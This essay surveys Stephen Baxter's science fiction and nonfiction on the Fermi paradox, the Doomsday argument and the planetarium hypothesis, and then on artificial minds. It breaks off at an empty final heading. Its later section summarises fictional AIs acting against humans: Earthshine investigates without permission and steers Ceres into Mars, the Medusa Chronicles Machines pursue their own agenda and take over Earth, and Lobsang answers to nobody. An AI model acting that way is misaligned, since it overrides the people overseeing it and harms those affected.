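# Stephen Baxter on Artificial Minds, the Fermi Paradox and Human Extinction

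## Baxter's career, his models and the Xeelee novels

Stephen Baxter, born in Liverpool in 1957, is a British writer of hard science fiction, the branch of the genre that tries to stay consistent with known science. For more than thirty years he has kept writing about why nobody has found any aliens, what artificial minds would want, and whether humanity can last. He gives his own views in essays, interviews and technical papers, while in his novels and stories he can suppose whatever a plot requires.

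Baxter studied mathematics at Cambridge and engineering at Southampton, then taught maths and physics and worked in information technology before becoming a full-time writer in 1995, according to the British Council's profile, *Stephen Baxter*. His engineering studies led to a doctorate in aeronautics but not to a research career. In a 1999 interview on the *About the Author* page of his official website, he said that the detail of research drove him crazy and the wider picture appealed to him more. He began sending stories to magazines when he was about sixteen. The British magazine *Interzone* bought the first one he sold, "The Xeelee Flower", in 1986 and published it in its Spring 1987 issue. His first novel, *Raft*, followed in 1991, and the newest one on the site is *Hearthspace* (September 2025). He co-wrote some of the novels in between with Arthur C. Clarke, Terry Pratchett or Alastair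 Reynolds.

Baxter also does a fair amount of semi-professional science. He is a Fellow of the British Interplanetary Society, which has published engineering studies of spaceflight since the 1930s, and from June 2004 he spent over two years on its design for a crewed base at the north pole of Mars. Among other things, he worked out how ten astronauts might drill an ice core and infer the planet's past climate from it. In a 2010 interview published in *Vector* (2011), the journal of the British Science Fiction Association, he mentioned an oversight task group on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mainly by looking for signals. He also gives papers to the H. G. Wells Society, and was its vice-president at the time of the interview. He called all this a sideline to the fiction. *Omegatropic* (2001) collects some of his essays and a little fiction.

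The SETI work bears on a puzzle that runs through his books. The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. Baxter's own short version, in an essay on *The Works of Stephen Baxter*, a page of Stephen Baxter's official website, is "if the aliens exist, how come we don't see them?" Distance alone is a poor answer, because of deep time: spans of millions or billions of years, in which species and stars come and go. A civilisation that arose early in the Galaxy's history has had time to cross it even in slow ships. Nor would it need many ships. A self-replicating machine builds copies of itself from the materials it finds, and so can spread without further help from its makers. (Baxter's Manifold novels, from 1999 onwards, each try a different answer to the paradox.)

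Baxter, a lapsed Catholic, thinks the Fermi paradox is older than Fermi. He compares it with the "silence of God" because SETI enthusiasts and believers both imagine a universe run by superior minds that do not show themselves.

### Wells, Stapledon and Clarke

The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Baxter, Stephen* places him in a British tradition from H. G. Wells through Olaf Stapledon to Arthur C. Clarke, writers who look at humanity over evolutionary time. Baxter has written about all three and took something different from each.

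Baxter took from Wells the idea that a story can make people feel a scientific theory. He told *Vector* that *The Time Machine* (1895) "made us feel in our guts the bleak grandeur of evolution", and in his view people cannot feel the truth of a thing until somebody has told a story about it. He wrote the authorised sequel, *The Time Ships* (1995). In a 2008 talk that he later put on his official website, he also drew a lesson from Wells about conflict between intelligent species. The First World War made Wells long for an end to war between humans. But Wells had studied under Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley, and when he wrote about two intelligent species meeting, they nearly always ended up fighting. In "The Grisly Folk" (1921), modern humans and Neanderthals fight to extermination because both want the same caves, flints and reindeer. Baxter compares this with Darwin's remark that the struggle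 for life is usually most severe between closely related species, because they need the same things.

The characters in Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) are whole human species, which succeed one another over immense periods. When the Sun becomes unstable, the Eighth Men have to migrate to Neptune. The critic Gary K. Wolfe, writing in *Vector*, likens Baxter's own published timeline to the scales of cosmic time that Stapledon added to *Star Maker* (1937). Wolfe adds that Stapledon could write an imaginary history with hardly any people in it, but that a modern novelist probably could not get one published. Baxter therefore needs individual characters who can witness the large events. His timeline covers billions of years and records the birth of only one person, the engineer Michael Poole, in AD 3621.

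Stapledon influenced Baxter a second time through Clarke, who in 2001 sent Baxter a passage from a 1945 letter between Stapledon and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. The passage contains the argument that a final utopia must somehow redeem the suffering that came before it. Baxter had been wondering what a civilisation able to do anything could still want, and the passage gave him the premise of *Transcendent* (2005), in which a mass mind of the far future meddles with our present in search of redemption.

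Baxter's theme of transcendence comes from Clarke. When James Palmer asked about his influences in an interview, Baxter named Clarke first, for "the big cosmic sweep". In his tribute after Clarke's death, he wrote that Clarke saw spacecraft and radio telescopes as ways of reaching towards something almost religious, and elsewhere he describes *Childhood's End* and *2001* as books about "godhood arising from within us". He told *Vector* that for people facing extinction, knowing that their descendants will become godlike may be a cold consolation, but it is still a consolation. There is mostly not even that consolation in the Xeelee books, where technology carries humanity a very long way but isn't enough.

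### A million years of war

Baxter invented the Xeelee (pronounced "ZEE-lee") to explain an image he had for his first story, of an astronaut sheltering from an exploding star behind an energy-absorbing sheet. Someone had to have made the sheet, so he attributed it to powerful aliens and kept them offstage. His next story was about humans of the far future, beaten and caged by superior aliens. When he decided that these were also the Xeelee, he had the two ends of a future history, and he has been filling in the middle ever since. Humanity's defeat was thus in place by the second story, before Baxter had worked out most of the reasons for it, which is a reason for caution about reading the series as a considered forecast.

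The main dates below come from the timeline on Stephen Baxter's official website, complete to September 2015.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13.5 billion years ago | First contact between the Xeelee and the photino birds |
| 10 billion years ago | Start of work on the Ring, the Xeelee's largest project |
| 1 billion years ago | First photino birds in the Sun |
| AD 3000 onwards | Humanity's first expansion to the stars |
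| AD 4874 to 5407 | Two alien occupations, by the Squeem and later the Qax |
| AD 12,659 | Start of the war with the Xeelee |
| AD 24,973 | Human conquest of the Galaxy's centre |
| c. AD 500,000 | Peak of human power, then retreat |
| c. AD 1,000,000 | Siege of the Solar System; defeat and imprisonment of humanity |
| c. AD 4,000,000 | Departure of the Xeelee through the Ring |
| c. AD 10,000,000 | Near-extinction of all life made of ordinary matter |

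Humanity starts as one of the weaker species in a crowded Galaxy. Two other species conquer humanity in turn, and it overthrows both. It then absorbs other peoples and their technologies until only the Xeelee are more powerful, and it attacks them.

Baxter has said that he put million-year wars in his early books without much thought about what they would involve. Writing *Evolution* (2002) changed his sense of scale. He told *Vector* that three million years is too short for a cormorant to evolve into a penguin, but sixty million is enough for something like a squirrel to evolve into an elephant or a whale. The war against the Xeelee lasts nearly a million years, several times longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Its fronts are thousands of light years long, so engagements last thousands of years even with faster-than-light ships, and over such periods the war would start to determine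 who survives and breeds. Baxter suspected that humans might end up evolving into child soldiers. In the later novels, human governments try and fail to keep the species in a single form for the war effort, and the timeline has humanity dividing around AD 40,000 and reuniting some fifty thousand years later.

In an uglier case, the characters of *Flux* (1993) are microscopic people living inside a neutron star, the small, extremely dense remnant of a dead star. Humans made them to serve the war and then abandoned them, and they have forgotten their purpose. Baxter says he is anti-war and distrusts leaders who govern by fear, and these stories do not praise the war. He took one military speech in the series directly from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary.

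All this effort hardly troubles the Xeelee. A character in *Ring* (1994), quoted in *Vector*, explains that the Xeelee had taken the place of gods in human minds, but these were gods that humans could attack, and did, "while the stars went out around us, all but ignored". Baxter said in the 1999 interview on his official website that humanity "never figures out what's going on".

The Xeelee are fighting another war, older than the Earth, and losing it. In "Blue Shift" (1989) a human pilot, Jim Bolder, flies a captured Xeelee ship to the Great Attractor, a region towards which our part of the universe is drifting, and finds the Xeelee building the Ring there. It is so massive that it pulls in galaxies, and the Xeelee mean to escape the universe through it.

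### Lieserl and the photino birds

*Ring* explains what they are running from, largely through one character, Lieserl. She is an artificial person whom Baxter had introduced in a short story of that name, set in AD 3951. She begins as a girl with a human body and grows up frighteningly fast. One day she has a satisfying quarrel with another child, Ginnie; the next day Ginnie is a head shorter than she is and no longer interests her. After this childhood Lieserl becomes an artificial intelligence inside the Sun, where she spends five million years studying it.

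She finds creatures living in the Sun and names them photino birds. They consist of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. (The photino is a hypothetical partner particle to the photon.) Dark matter barely interacts with ordinary matter, so such creatures could pass through a star and feel little except its gravity. The birds gather around the core and drain energy from it. Fusion there stops, and the star ages early into a white dwarf, a small, dense remnant that slowly cools. Astronomers expect the real Sun to keep fusing hydrogen steadily for about another five billion years, but in Baxter's timeline that phase ends around AD 4,000,000.

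The birds do this because they nest in stars, and a star that might explode is unsafe for them. *Ring* describes them as unwilling to put up with "young, hot, dangerous stars", so they hurry every star into a state in which nothing more will happen to it. Life on planets needs a star that stays hot for billions of years. The two kinds of life depend on the same stars but need them in incompatible states, so their conflict isn't a misunderstanding that could be cleared up. The birds' motive for putting out the Sun, as the novel describes it, has nothing to do with humans, so they aren't attacking humanity.

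It is less clear how far the birds intend any of this. The novel describes a decision and an engineering project, while the critic Jonathan McCalmont, in *Vector*, calls the birds only "semi-sentient". According to Baxter's timeline, they began assaulting the Xeelee's Ring about five billion years ago and start to destroy it for good around AD 4,900,000. That looks more like deliberate hostility towards a rival than innocent housekeeping. But the birds need not hate the Xeelee to attack them, since the Xeelee belong to the universe of hot stars that the birds are trying to shut down.

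Here Baxter departs somewhat from Wells. The humans of the series fight a Wellsian war against beings of ordinary matter who want the same galaxies. But the photino birds, the species that wipes them out, are as distant from humans as a living thing could be, and by Darwin's rule should have been the least threat to them. The rule fails because both species need stars, and neither has any reason to notice the other until the stars start to die. The last humans in the book, who left in AD 3953 on the *Great Northern*, return after five million years to a ruined Sun. They escape by following the Xeelee through the Ring into another universe.

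Baxter holds a milder form of this view outside his fiction. He told Palmer that life could arise "anywhere energy flows". His gut feeling was that alien minds are probably out there but very strange, "perhaps with supremely different goals to us".

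## Baxter's answers to the Fermi paradox

Some alien civilisations should have had time to reach us. The astronomer Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, estimates that colonising the Galaxy would take between one million and a hundred million years, while a typical Earth-like planet in it is nearly two billion years older than ours. Baxter has never settled on a single explanation for their absence. In an essay on the roots of the Manifold series, on his official website, he describes the explanation each of the three novels explores. In *Manifold: Time* (1999) humanity is alone. In *Manifold: Space* (2000) something regularly reduces life everywhere to pond life, and in *Manifold: Origin* (2001) the aliens exist but are hiding. The novels share their main characters, above all the frustrated astronaut Reid Malenfant, but each is set in its own universe, so the explanations don't have to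 agree.

Explaining why one civilisation might be missing is much easier than explaining why they all are. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain the silence, because the rest could still be visible across the sky. Ćirković therefore prefers explanations that need few independent causes. Baxter's three answers differ greatly in how well they meet this standard.

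### Alone

The strongest of Baxter's answers is that we are alone, since it doesn't require aliens to behave in any particular way. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that being alone shouldn't surprise us. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying their best guesses for how often planets form, how often life starts on them, and so on. But some of those factors are uncertain by many powers of ten, so the average can be high even if we are probably alone. For example, if there is one chance in ten that the Galaxy holds ten million civilisations, and nine chances in ten that it holds only ours, the average is about a million.

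*Time* explains the silence by supposing that intelligent life hardly ever evolves. According to *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on travel between galaxies, the silence would then have no implications for our future, but we would have reason to worry if intelligent life tends to destroy itself before it spreads into space. *Time* still predicts human extinction, on separate grounds.

In *Time*, a mathematician, Cornelius Taine, persuades Malenfant that humanity probably has only a couple of centuries left. Malenfant's search for a way out leads to an asteroid and a gateway onto the far future, where humanity's descendants have survived to the end of the stars without finding anyone else. Baxter had outlined an end-of-time novel in 1993 and put it aside. He found the idea of humanity growing old alone in a dying universe "pretty desolating", and the descendants seem to agree. Taine's prediction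 comes true only because they choose to reach back to the twenty-first century and destroy our universe early, which gives rise to new ones better suited to life. In the 1999 interview on his official website, Baxter described this as a sacrifice for the races to come, "our metaphorical children".

### The Doomsday argument

Taine's prediction comes from the Doomsday argument that our place in the order of human births makes a very long human future less probable than we thought. The physicist Brandon Carter originated the argument, and in the novel, the predicted disaster is called the Carter catastrophe.

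The argument works like a draw from a box. The box holds either ten numbered balls or a thousand, and you think the two equally likely. You draw number 7. The chance of that was one in ten with the small box and one in a thousand with the large one, so you should now favour the small box by 100 to 1. The argument treats your own birth as such a draw. If there will be N humans in all, and you could equally well have been any of them, the chance of your having your particular place is 1/N. The updated probability of each total is therefore proportional to its prior probability divided by N. (Totals smaller than the number of people born so far drop out.)

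If 200 billion and 200 trillion were equally likely beforehand as the total number of people who will ever live, dividing the probability of each by its size gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller. Somewhat over 100 billion people have lived so far, and about 130 million are born each year. At that rate humanity would reach the smaller total in six or seven hundred years and the larger in about a million and a half. The starting odds still matter, because someone who began by thinking the larger total a thousand times likelier would end up thinking the two equally likely.

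One objection is that nobody knows who belongs in the box. It might hold only *Homo sapiens*, or Neanderthals too, or every being able to follow the argument. Defenders reply that any reasonable choice of this "reference class" still shifts the odds towards a smaller total. That is fair, but what the conclusion means also depends on the choice. If the class leaves out posthumans (beings descended from or made by humans but no longer human in body or mind), the last human birth might mark a change of species rather than a catastrophe.

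A more direct objection uses the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that there are many observers, because you were more likely to exist if there were more of them. On this view, you should first multiply the probability of each total by N. Dividing by N in the Doomsday argument then cancels this multiplication, so the odds in the example return to evens.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that the assumption leads to implausible conclusions. Suppose physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepted the assumption could tell them to skip the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers was almost certainly true. Some defenders of the assumption accept this consequence, but most people find it hard to believe.

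Counting observers without the assumption has odd results too. Ćirković describes Ken Olum's puzzle about Type III civilisations, which use the energy output of a whole galaxy (the third level of the Kardashev scale, which Baxter writes as K3). One of these might contain 10¹⁹ observers, against about 10¹⁰ on Earth. Even if 99% of civilisations are small, nearly all observers live in the large ones, so we should expect to live in one, and we don't. Ćirković thinks Olum's reasoning has faults. A believer in the Doomsday argument could also reply that large civilisations must be extremely rare, which is more or less the doomsday conclusion. Philosophers have not settled whether we may treat ourselves as a random draw at all, though the arithmetic isn't in dispute.

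### Knocked back to pond life

*Space* grew out of stories Baxter had been writing about aliens who travel between the stars through teleport gates limited to the speed of light. He started to wonder why none of them had invented anything better. If a disaster regularly resets the whole Galaxy, every civilisation alive today has had roughly the same time to develop since the last one. That explains why the aliens are no more advanced than they are, and why none of them took over the Galaxy long ago.

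The first aliens to appear in the novel are the Gaijin, machine beings whom humans discover working in the asteroid belt. Their arrival is puzzling because they, or somebody else, could have come at any time in the past few billion years. Malenfant follows them through their gates and learns that others did come. Wave after wave of colonists has spread through the Galaxy, and each has been destroyed when neutron stars collided, releasing enough radiation to sterilise planets over enormous distances.

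Astronomers do observe such gamma-ray bursts, and Ćirković uses one as his example of a good explanation, because a single event could cut off the development of intelligent life over a large part of the Galaxy without different civilisations having to make the same mistake. In answers of this type, he writes, the aliens "have been prevented from coming/manifesting yet", and he thinks these answers give the best grounds for guarded optimism about SETI.

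The reset mechanism has to do more in *Space* than in Ćirković's account. He defines an advanced civilisation as one that natural hazards can no longer wipe out, so a burst has to strike before life reaches that stage. Baxter's resets have to destroy peoples who already live around many stars. They also have to work on visitors from other galaxies. *Eternity in six hours* argues that a civilisation able to colonise other stars could colonise other galaxies too. A disaster confined to our Galaxy would therefore not have stopped civilisations that started elsewhere. Whatever silenced the earlier civilisations presumably still threatens ours. Ćirković makes that point about almost every answer to the paradox, and the characters in *Space* face the same threat.

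### Hiding

For *Origin*, Baxter wanted a "spooky" solution and looked for "something suitably paranoid". In the novel, a large red moon replaces our own. Several human-like species live on it, brought there from other versions of the Earth, and unseen engineers have been sending it from one universe to another. If the engineers work between universes, searching the sky of a single universe is a poor way to find them.

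Scientists have proposed plainer versions of hiding. The physicist Stephen Webb, in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?*, describes John Ball's zoo scenario of 1973, in which advanced civilisations have set the Earth aside as a nature reserve. But for most of its history the Earth had only microbes, and it isn't clear why anyone would have protected those. In Martyn Fogg's 1987 answer, intelligent species fill the Galaxy before the Solar System forms, and once they have stopped expanding, they value knowledge most. A living planet is then worth more to them as a source of information than as a place to settle. Fogg estimated that only 0.6% of stars have one, so these species lose little by leaving those planets alone.

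This is probably the strongest case for hiding, but one civilisation could spoil it by breaking the agreement. Webb doubts that any club could make all its members comply, because the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and no message travels faster than light. He also asks why there is no sign of their engineering elsewhere in the Galaxy, since protecting one planet shouldn't require them to stop building everywhere.

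### The planetarium

Baxter's own scientific paper, *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (Baxter, 2001), published in the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society, avoids that last objection by suggesting that we may live inside an artificial universe, perhaps a virtual reality, designed to make the real one look empty. Its builders are aliens who want to hide themselves, whereas in Bostrom's better-known simulation argument of 2003 an advanced civilisation simulates its ancestors and may simply not have bothered to include other species.

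He then asks what it would cost. His standard is a perfect simulation, one that no conceivable test could tell from the original. Webb gives the steps. Physics limits how much information any object can contain, and Jacob Bekenstein worked out the limit:

information in bits ≤ 2.5 × 10⁴³ × mass in kilograms × radius in metres

The limit is about a million bits for a hydrogen atom and about 10⁴⁵ for a human being. Real objects seem to hold far less, but the limit is the most that a perfect copy might have to handle. For material of constant density, doubling the radius multiplies the mass by eight and the limit by sixteen. Thermodynamics then gives the energy needed, which is compared with what a civilisation has available. The table lists the sizes reported by Webb alongside the power figures that the website Universe Today gives for the Kardashev scale.

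| Civilisation | Power | Largest perfect simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Type I (a planet) | about 4 × 10¹² watts | 10,000 square kilometres of the Earth's surface, 1 kilometre high |
| Type II (a star) | about 4 × 10²⁶ watts | Enough to deceive Columbus, but perhaps not Captain Cook |
| Type III (a galaxy) | about 4 × 10³⁷ watts | A sphere of about 100 AU in radius |

The main results of Baxter's paper are that a Type III civilisation could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation, but that no conceivable generator could do the same for a connected human culture spread over about 100 light years.

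Ćirković groups the planetarium hypothesis with the zoo hypothesis among the answers he calls "solipsist", which deny that we see what is really there. He finds most of them untestable, or testable only over immense distances and times, and calls the whole class "a council of despair". He also objects that the planetarium hypothesis needs many alien cultures to behave alike. That objection seems weaker here than against the zoo hypothesis, because a single builder who enclosed us completely could hide all the other cultures, however they behaved.

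Baxter's second result is a way to test the idea. If humans settle a region 100 light years wide and everything still behaves consistently, they are not in a perfect planetarium. Webb calls the idea a "hypothesis" because it can be tested, and he doesn't give the zoo scenario that name. He thinks part of the test has already been done. When Baxter wrote, no spacecraft had gone 100 AU from the Sun. By the time of Webb's book, Voyager 1 was at 127 AU and had not hit a barrier, so Webb concludes that we don't live in a perfect simulation.

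Voyager 1 is now roughly 170 AU out, past Baxter's limit of 100 AU, but that limit is a rough estimate, and a builder with somewhat more than one galaxy's power might manage the difference, which is less than a factor of two. The limit of 100 light years is much safer, since a sphere 100 light years across has a radius some 30,000 times larger than a Type III civilisation can fill.

The builders of an imperfect simulation could leave out whatever nobody was likely to examine. Webb's example is ancient Sumer, whose people were never going to dig 200 metres down. Such shortcuts save enormous amounts of energy, so the energy argument no longer rules out a simulation, but somebody might find a mistake. Webb counts this as a test of the planetarium hypothesis. In principle it is one, but only finding an inconsistency would count as evidence. If physicists find none, the builders may have been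 careful or may have repaired the fault in time, which makes the planetarium hypothesis about as hard to refute as the zoo hypothesis.

Even the test for a perfect planetarium assumes that its builders live under the same physics as we do. Webb concedes that the argument can't go any further if they don't. There has been a similar dispute about simulations in general. In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza also compared the information in a simulated universe with the energy needed to run it, and concluded that it is nearly impossible that we live in one. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, objects that the constraints are weaker than Vazza claims. According to Webb, Baxter proposed the planetarium only as a possibility to eliminate.

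### Hostile answers

The aliens in all these answers are absent, dead or discreet. In two other places Baxter's fiction explains the silence by force.

The Firstborn appear in the three Time Odyssey novels, which Baxter wrote with Clarke, so the idea isn't his alone. They were the first intelligent species, and they noticed early on that the universe's useful energy would run out. To make it last, they destroy younger civilisations before these can use much of it. In *Sunstorm* (2005), they do this by disturbing the Sun so that it will scorch the Earth.

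Scientists have discussed the idea of saving energy for the distant future, though not the killing. Anders Sandberg and colleagues suggested that old civilisations might be asleep, waiting for the universe to cool so that computation takes less energy. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) argues that Sandberg's group got the thermodynamics wrong and that aliens have no need to wait. This removes a reason to sleep, but aliens would still have a reason to hoard energy because the supply is finite.

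Killing humanity today would save the Firstborn almost no energy, because the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts whether anyone uses it or not, some twenty trillion times what humanity consumes. The policy makes sense only as a way of stopping a species that would otherwise spread across many stars. As an answer to the Fermi paradox, it has one advantage over the zoo hypothesis, because a single culture with a head start doesn't need anyone else's agreement. But it has to succeed nearly every time. The humans of *Sunstorm* survive by building a giant shield in space, and if they can do it with the technology of the 2040s, other species presumably have too.

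In Baxter's solo novel *Galaxias* (2021), the Sun disappears for a day. The characters work out that a very old intelligence, which they name Galaxias, moved it to warn humanity to stay at home. Again there is only one enforcer, but it may only need to threaten, whereas the Firstborn would kill. The speed of light remains a problem, since one mind policing a whole galaxy would learn of most offences thousands of years late.

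Baxter's 2008 talk on Wells, also on Stephen Baxter's official website, deals with the practical side of this. At the time people in SETI were arguing fiercely over whether to send signals to the stars. Opponents said that some aliens must be warlike, and that advertising our presence would invite disaster. Their argument has the same shape as the objection to the zoo: a single civilisation that behaves differently from the rest is enough. (In his story "Turing's Apples" even receiving a signal turns out to be dangerous.)

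Baxter traces the fear to Wells. In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), a party of humans approaches the Martians under a white flag, hoping to show that they too are intelligent, and the Martians burn them. Baxter wrote the authorised sequel, *The Massacre of Mankind* (2017), in which the Martians return better prepared. In Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), the two species learn to talk, but the traveller Cavor tells the Moon's ruler so much about human wars that he gets himself killed. Baxter doesn't endorse the pessimists in the talk. He reports that many people in SETI expect Darwinian conflict everywhere in the universe, contrasts this with Wells's longing for an end to war, and calls the contradiction "dismaying".

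### The silence of God

In a 2005 essay on the same website, Baxter compares the Fermi paradox with the silence of God. He argues that religions taught people how to ask such questions long before science fiction did, and doesn't offer the comparison as another solution. He repeats a story in which Bertrand Russell, asked how he would account for his atheism if he met God, said he would ask why the evidence for God's existence was so poor. A SETI researcher could ask the hidden engineers of *Origin* or the builders of a planetarium much the same question.

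Webb thinks we now know enough to recognise even very advanced aliens as master engineers rather than gods. Baxter is more willing to call them gods. He allows that the premises of all our religions may be wrong, but suggests that thousands of years of thinking about God could still prove useful as "a kind of vast practice run" for meeting "the real gods out there".

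## Artificial minds and self-replicating machines

In Baxter's fiction, Lieserl spends five million years inside the Sun and never turns against the people who put her there. Other machines are less dependable, and a few dismantle worlds. How well people get on with a machine depends little on its intelligence, and usually more on whether it still needs the things that people need.

### Allies

In *Sunstorm*, which Baxter wrote with Clarke, Aristotle is an artificial mind spread through the Earth's communication networks. When the Firstborn disturb the Sun, Aristotle helps people prepare, along with Thales, a similar mind on the Moon, and Athena, which runs a giant shield. No human crew could keep all of this flimsy structure correctly angled through the storm, so people hand the job to Athena. Once the storm begins, they can do little except trust it. The machines cooperate, and humanity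 survives.

Aristotle's hardware is on the Earth, and a storm that sterilised the planet would destroy it too, so during the crisis the machines and the people want the same thing. This makes the storm a poor test of what Aristotle would do if it had to choose between saving itself and saving humanity.

Lobsang, in the Long Earth novels, which Baxter wrote with Terry Pratchett, runs on computers but says that he is a Tibetan motorcycle repairman who died and was reincarnated as a program. He has persuaded a court that he is human. His legal strategy is clever because he claims that he was already a person and has only changed bodies. If he had argued that a program can be a person, the judges would have had to decide what makes anyone a person. No test could settle whether his claim is true, and any other program could make the same claim about some other dead man.

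His claim also doesn't settle how the law should treat his copies. Lobsang can run several versions of himself at once, in different bodies, while laws are written for people who are in one place at a time. If one copy signs a contract, it is unclear whether the others are bound by it. If every copy had a vote, he could win elections by buying computers to run more copies.

The AI Lobsang mostly wants to explore the Long Earth, an endless chain of parallel worlds, and to understand people. Nobody really controls him. The closest anyone comes is Sister Agnes, a dead nun he brings back in an artificial body in *The Long War* (2013) without asking her first, partly so that somebody will stand up to him. In *The Long Utopia* (2015) he tries to live with her as an ordinary farmer.

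Much of this should not be credited to Baxter alone. The critic Abigail Nussbaum finds it hard to imagine two authors more different in style and interests than Baxter and Pratchett. In *Lightspeed*'s *Interview: Stephen Baxter* (2016), Baxter said that he brought the maps and timelines to the Long Earth, while Pratchett was brilliant at taking a character and exploring his motives. Pratchett had already used the name Lobsang for a character in his novel *Thief of Time*.

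Baxter's *World Engines: Destroyer* (2019) also has helpful machines. Another version of Reid Malenfant wakes after centuries in cold storage, and an android called Bartholomew looks after him. *Russell Letson Reviews World Engines* (Letson, 2020) describes other artificial intelligences that help maintain the world. People have given up on space and seem content to wait for a planetary collision a few thousand years away. A young woman, Deirdra, refuses to accept this and spends her life finding a way to save the Earth. When Baxter described the plot in an interview, he connected people's resignation with the collision and didn't mention the machines, so the book may not be meant as a warning that good caretakers make people passive.

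### From labour to war

*The Medusa Chronicles* (2016), which Baxter wrote with Alastair Reynolds, explores in much more detail how such a relationship could go wrong. It is a sequel to Clarke's 1971 story "A Meeting with Medusa", in which Howard Falcon takes a balloon into the clouds of Jupiter and meets the huge creatures that live there. Falcon survived a terrible accident only by becoming a cyborg. Clarke's ending suggests that both humans and machines will need him in the troubled centuries to come, and Baxter told *Lightspeed* that this line made the young Reynolds wonder what the trouble would be.

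In *The Medusa Chronicles*, according to David Switzer's review, robots at the edge of the Solar System mine ice and fling it towards the inner planets, where people want the water and nitrogen. The operation, worth billions, suddenly stops after an incident. Adam, the Machine in charge, may have become conscious, and the authorities send Falcon to erase the last month of its memory.

Erasing Adam's memories would be a repair if Adam isn't conscious, but if it is, the erasure would destroy whoever it has become in that month. Those memories are also the best evidence of whether Adam is conscious, and the authorities who want them erased stand to lose a great deal of money if it is. An honest investigation would have to come from somebody else, which is presumably one reason Falcon is in the story.

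The Machines' next important workplace is Jupiter, whose atmosphere contains helium-3, a fuel for relatively clean fusion that is extremely scarce on the Earth. Baxter mentions a study in which one uncrewed interstellar probe would use up the Earth's whole supply. People can't easily live in Jupiter, so they send Machines to run the floating factories, but for the same reason they can't supervise them. Jupiter has over three hundred times the mass of the Earth, and Baxter describes it as "like a pocket universe" in an essay on his official website. The Machines start exploring its interior, make contact with the native life and, as he told *Lightspeed*, begin "pursuing their own agenda".

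According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Medusa Chronicles*, the story covers almost eight hundred years, during which robots slowly become self-aware and seek autonomy. Human attitudes harden over the same period. In a passage Switzer quotes, a character tells Falcon that both of them have become an embarrassment, the speaker for "a touch too much sympathy for Machines". Eventually the Machines take over the Earth while Falcon watches. SFBook's review describes a final crisis, with little hope of a settlement, between the Machines and a harsh dictatorship that rules what is left of human society. The Machines' pursuit of autonomy therefore ends with them deciding where humans can live, and humans are fighting for their freedom under a government that has already taken most of it.

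Falcon is an odd ambassador between humans and machines. Barnes & Noble's *The Medusa Chronicles Is Thoughtful Sci-Fi That Transcends Nostalgia* notes that the rest of humanity ostracises him and has largely rejected the technology that saved his life. If people had accepted it, there might have been millions of cyborgs, and it would have been hard to separate humans from machines. Because Falcon belongs to neither side, he can talk to both but has no followers to offer them.

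Baxter did not present any of this as a forecast. The novel is an alternate history in which spaceflight is very advanced and computers are comparatively primitive. He explained that in 1971 Clarke expected machines like HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, "mainframes with personalities", and didn't foresee the internet, where many dumb machines join up into one smart network. The Machines are individuals with names because Clarke's future called for it. (Baxter's contrast has blurred since 2016, now that people talk to language models that run in networked data centres but answer as a single character.)

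It is also hard to say which author is responsible for what. Baxter wrote more of the earlier episodes and Reynolds more of the later ones, but both revised the whole book several times, and Baxter calls the result "something in between". Di Filippo (2016), in *Paul Di Filippo reviews Stephen Baxter & Alastair Reynolds*, could not tell where one author's work ended and the other's began.

### Earthshine

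Baxter had already created such a rival in Earthshine, a character in *Proxima* (2013) and *Ultima* (2014). Earthshine is one of three powerful artificial minds that governments distrust but can't get rid of. He was made by combining the minds of several human beings, and he can be charming. He is preoccupied with finding out who left the strange gateways that people have discovered on other planets, and he investigates without asking permission.

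In *Ultima*, Earthshine's search leads him to ancient minds formed by microbes deep inside the rocks of planets. They have taken no notice of anyone, so he gets their attention by steering the dwarf planet Ceres into Mars.

Adam's people have a grievance, and somebody could in principle have negotiated with them at the start. Earthshine has no quarrel with humanity. He wants an answer to a question, and others suffer the damage he does to get it. Being built out of people does little to keep him loyal to them, since plenty of ordinary people have sacrificed others to a cause. He is also far more powerful than they were, and can move a dwarf planet.

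### Machines that spread

Self-replicating machines pose a different problem, because there may be no distinct individual to negotiate with. The Universal Constructors of *The Time Ships* (1995) have inherited a frozen, abandoned Earth from the humans who built their ancestors. Each Constructor consists of vast numbers of tiny machines, which it can exchange with its neighbours, so it isn't clear where one mind ends and the next begins.

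They want unlimited knowledge. A finite universe can hold only a finite amount, so they build ships to travel back to the beginning of time and cross from there into a history where knowledge is infinite. They take Wells's Time Traveller with them and later return him home. No human could have stopped them, but he is fairly safe with them because they want nothing he has. The Gaijin of *Manifold: Space* are also machines that spread, and they too are more curious than hostile.

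*Moonseed* (1998) is about replication with no visible mind behind it. An astronaut brings back a rock from Apollo 18, a mission NASA cancelled in reality, and the dust in it turns ordinary rock into more dust. Engineers call the general idea grey goo, a swarm of tiny replicators that converts everything it touches into copies of themselves. The first clue is that Venus explodes, and then the dust gets loose on Earth. Nobody finds a way to bargain with it or threaten it. A few people escape to the Moon, but the Earth is lost.

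Repeated doubling explains why the characters have so little time. If one gram of the dust doubled in mass at regular intervals, it would need about 92 doublings to equal the mass of the Earth. After 82 doublings it would have consumed less than a thousandth of the planet, and it would consume the rest in the last ten, so anyone who waited for large-scale proof would be too late.

In practice a replicator's growth would slow well before that, because only the part touching fresh rock can take in new material. Blowing Venus apart against its own gravity would also take roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in five days, far more than any chemical reaction in the rock could supply, so Baxter has to give the dust some exotic physics. The early part of the story, in which something spreads through the ground faster than geologists can map it, is easier to believe than the exploding planets.

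### A mind sent as a message

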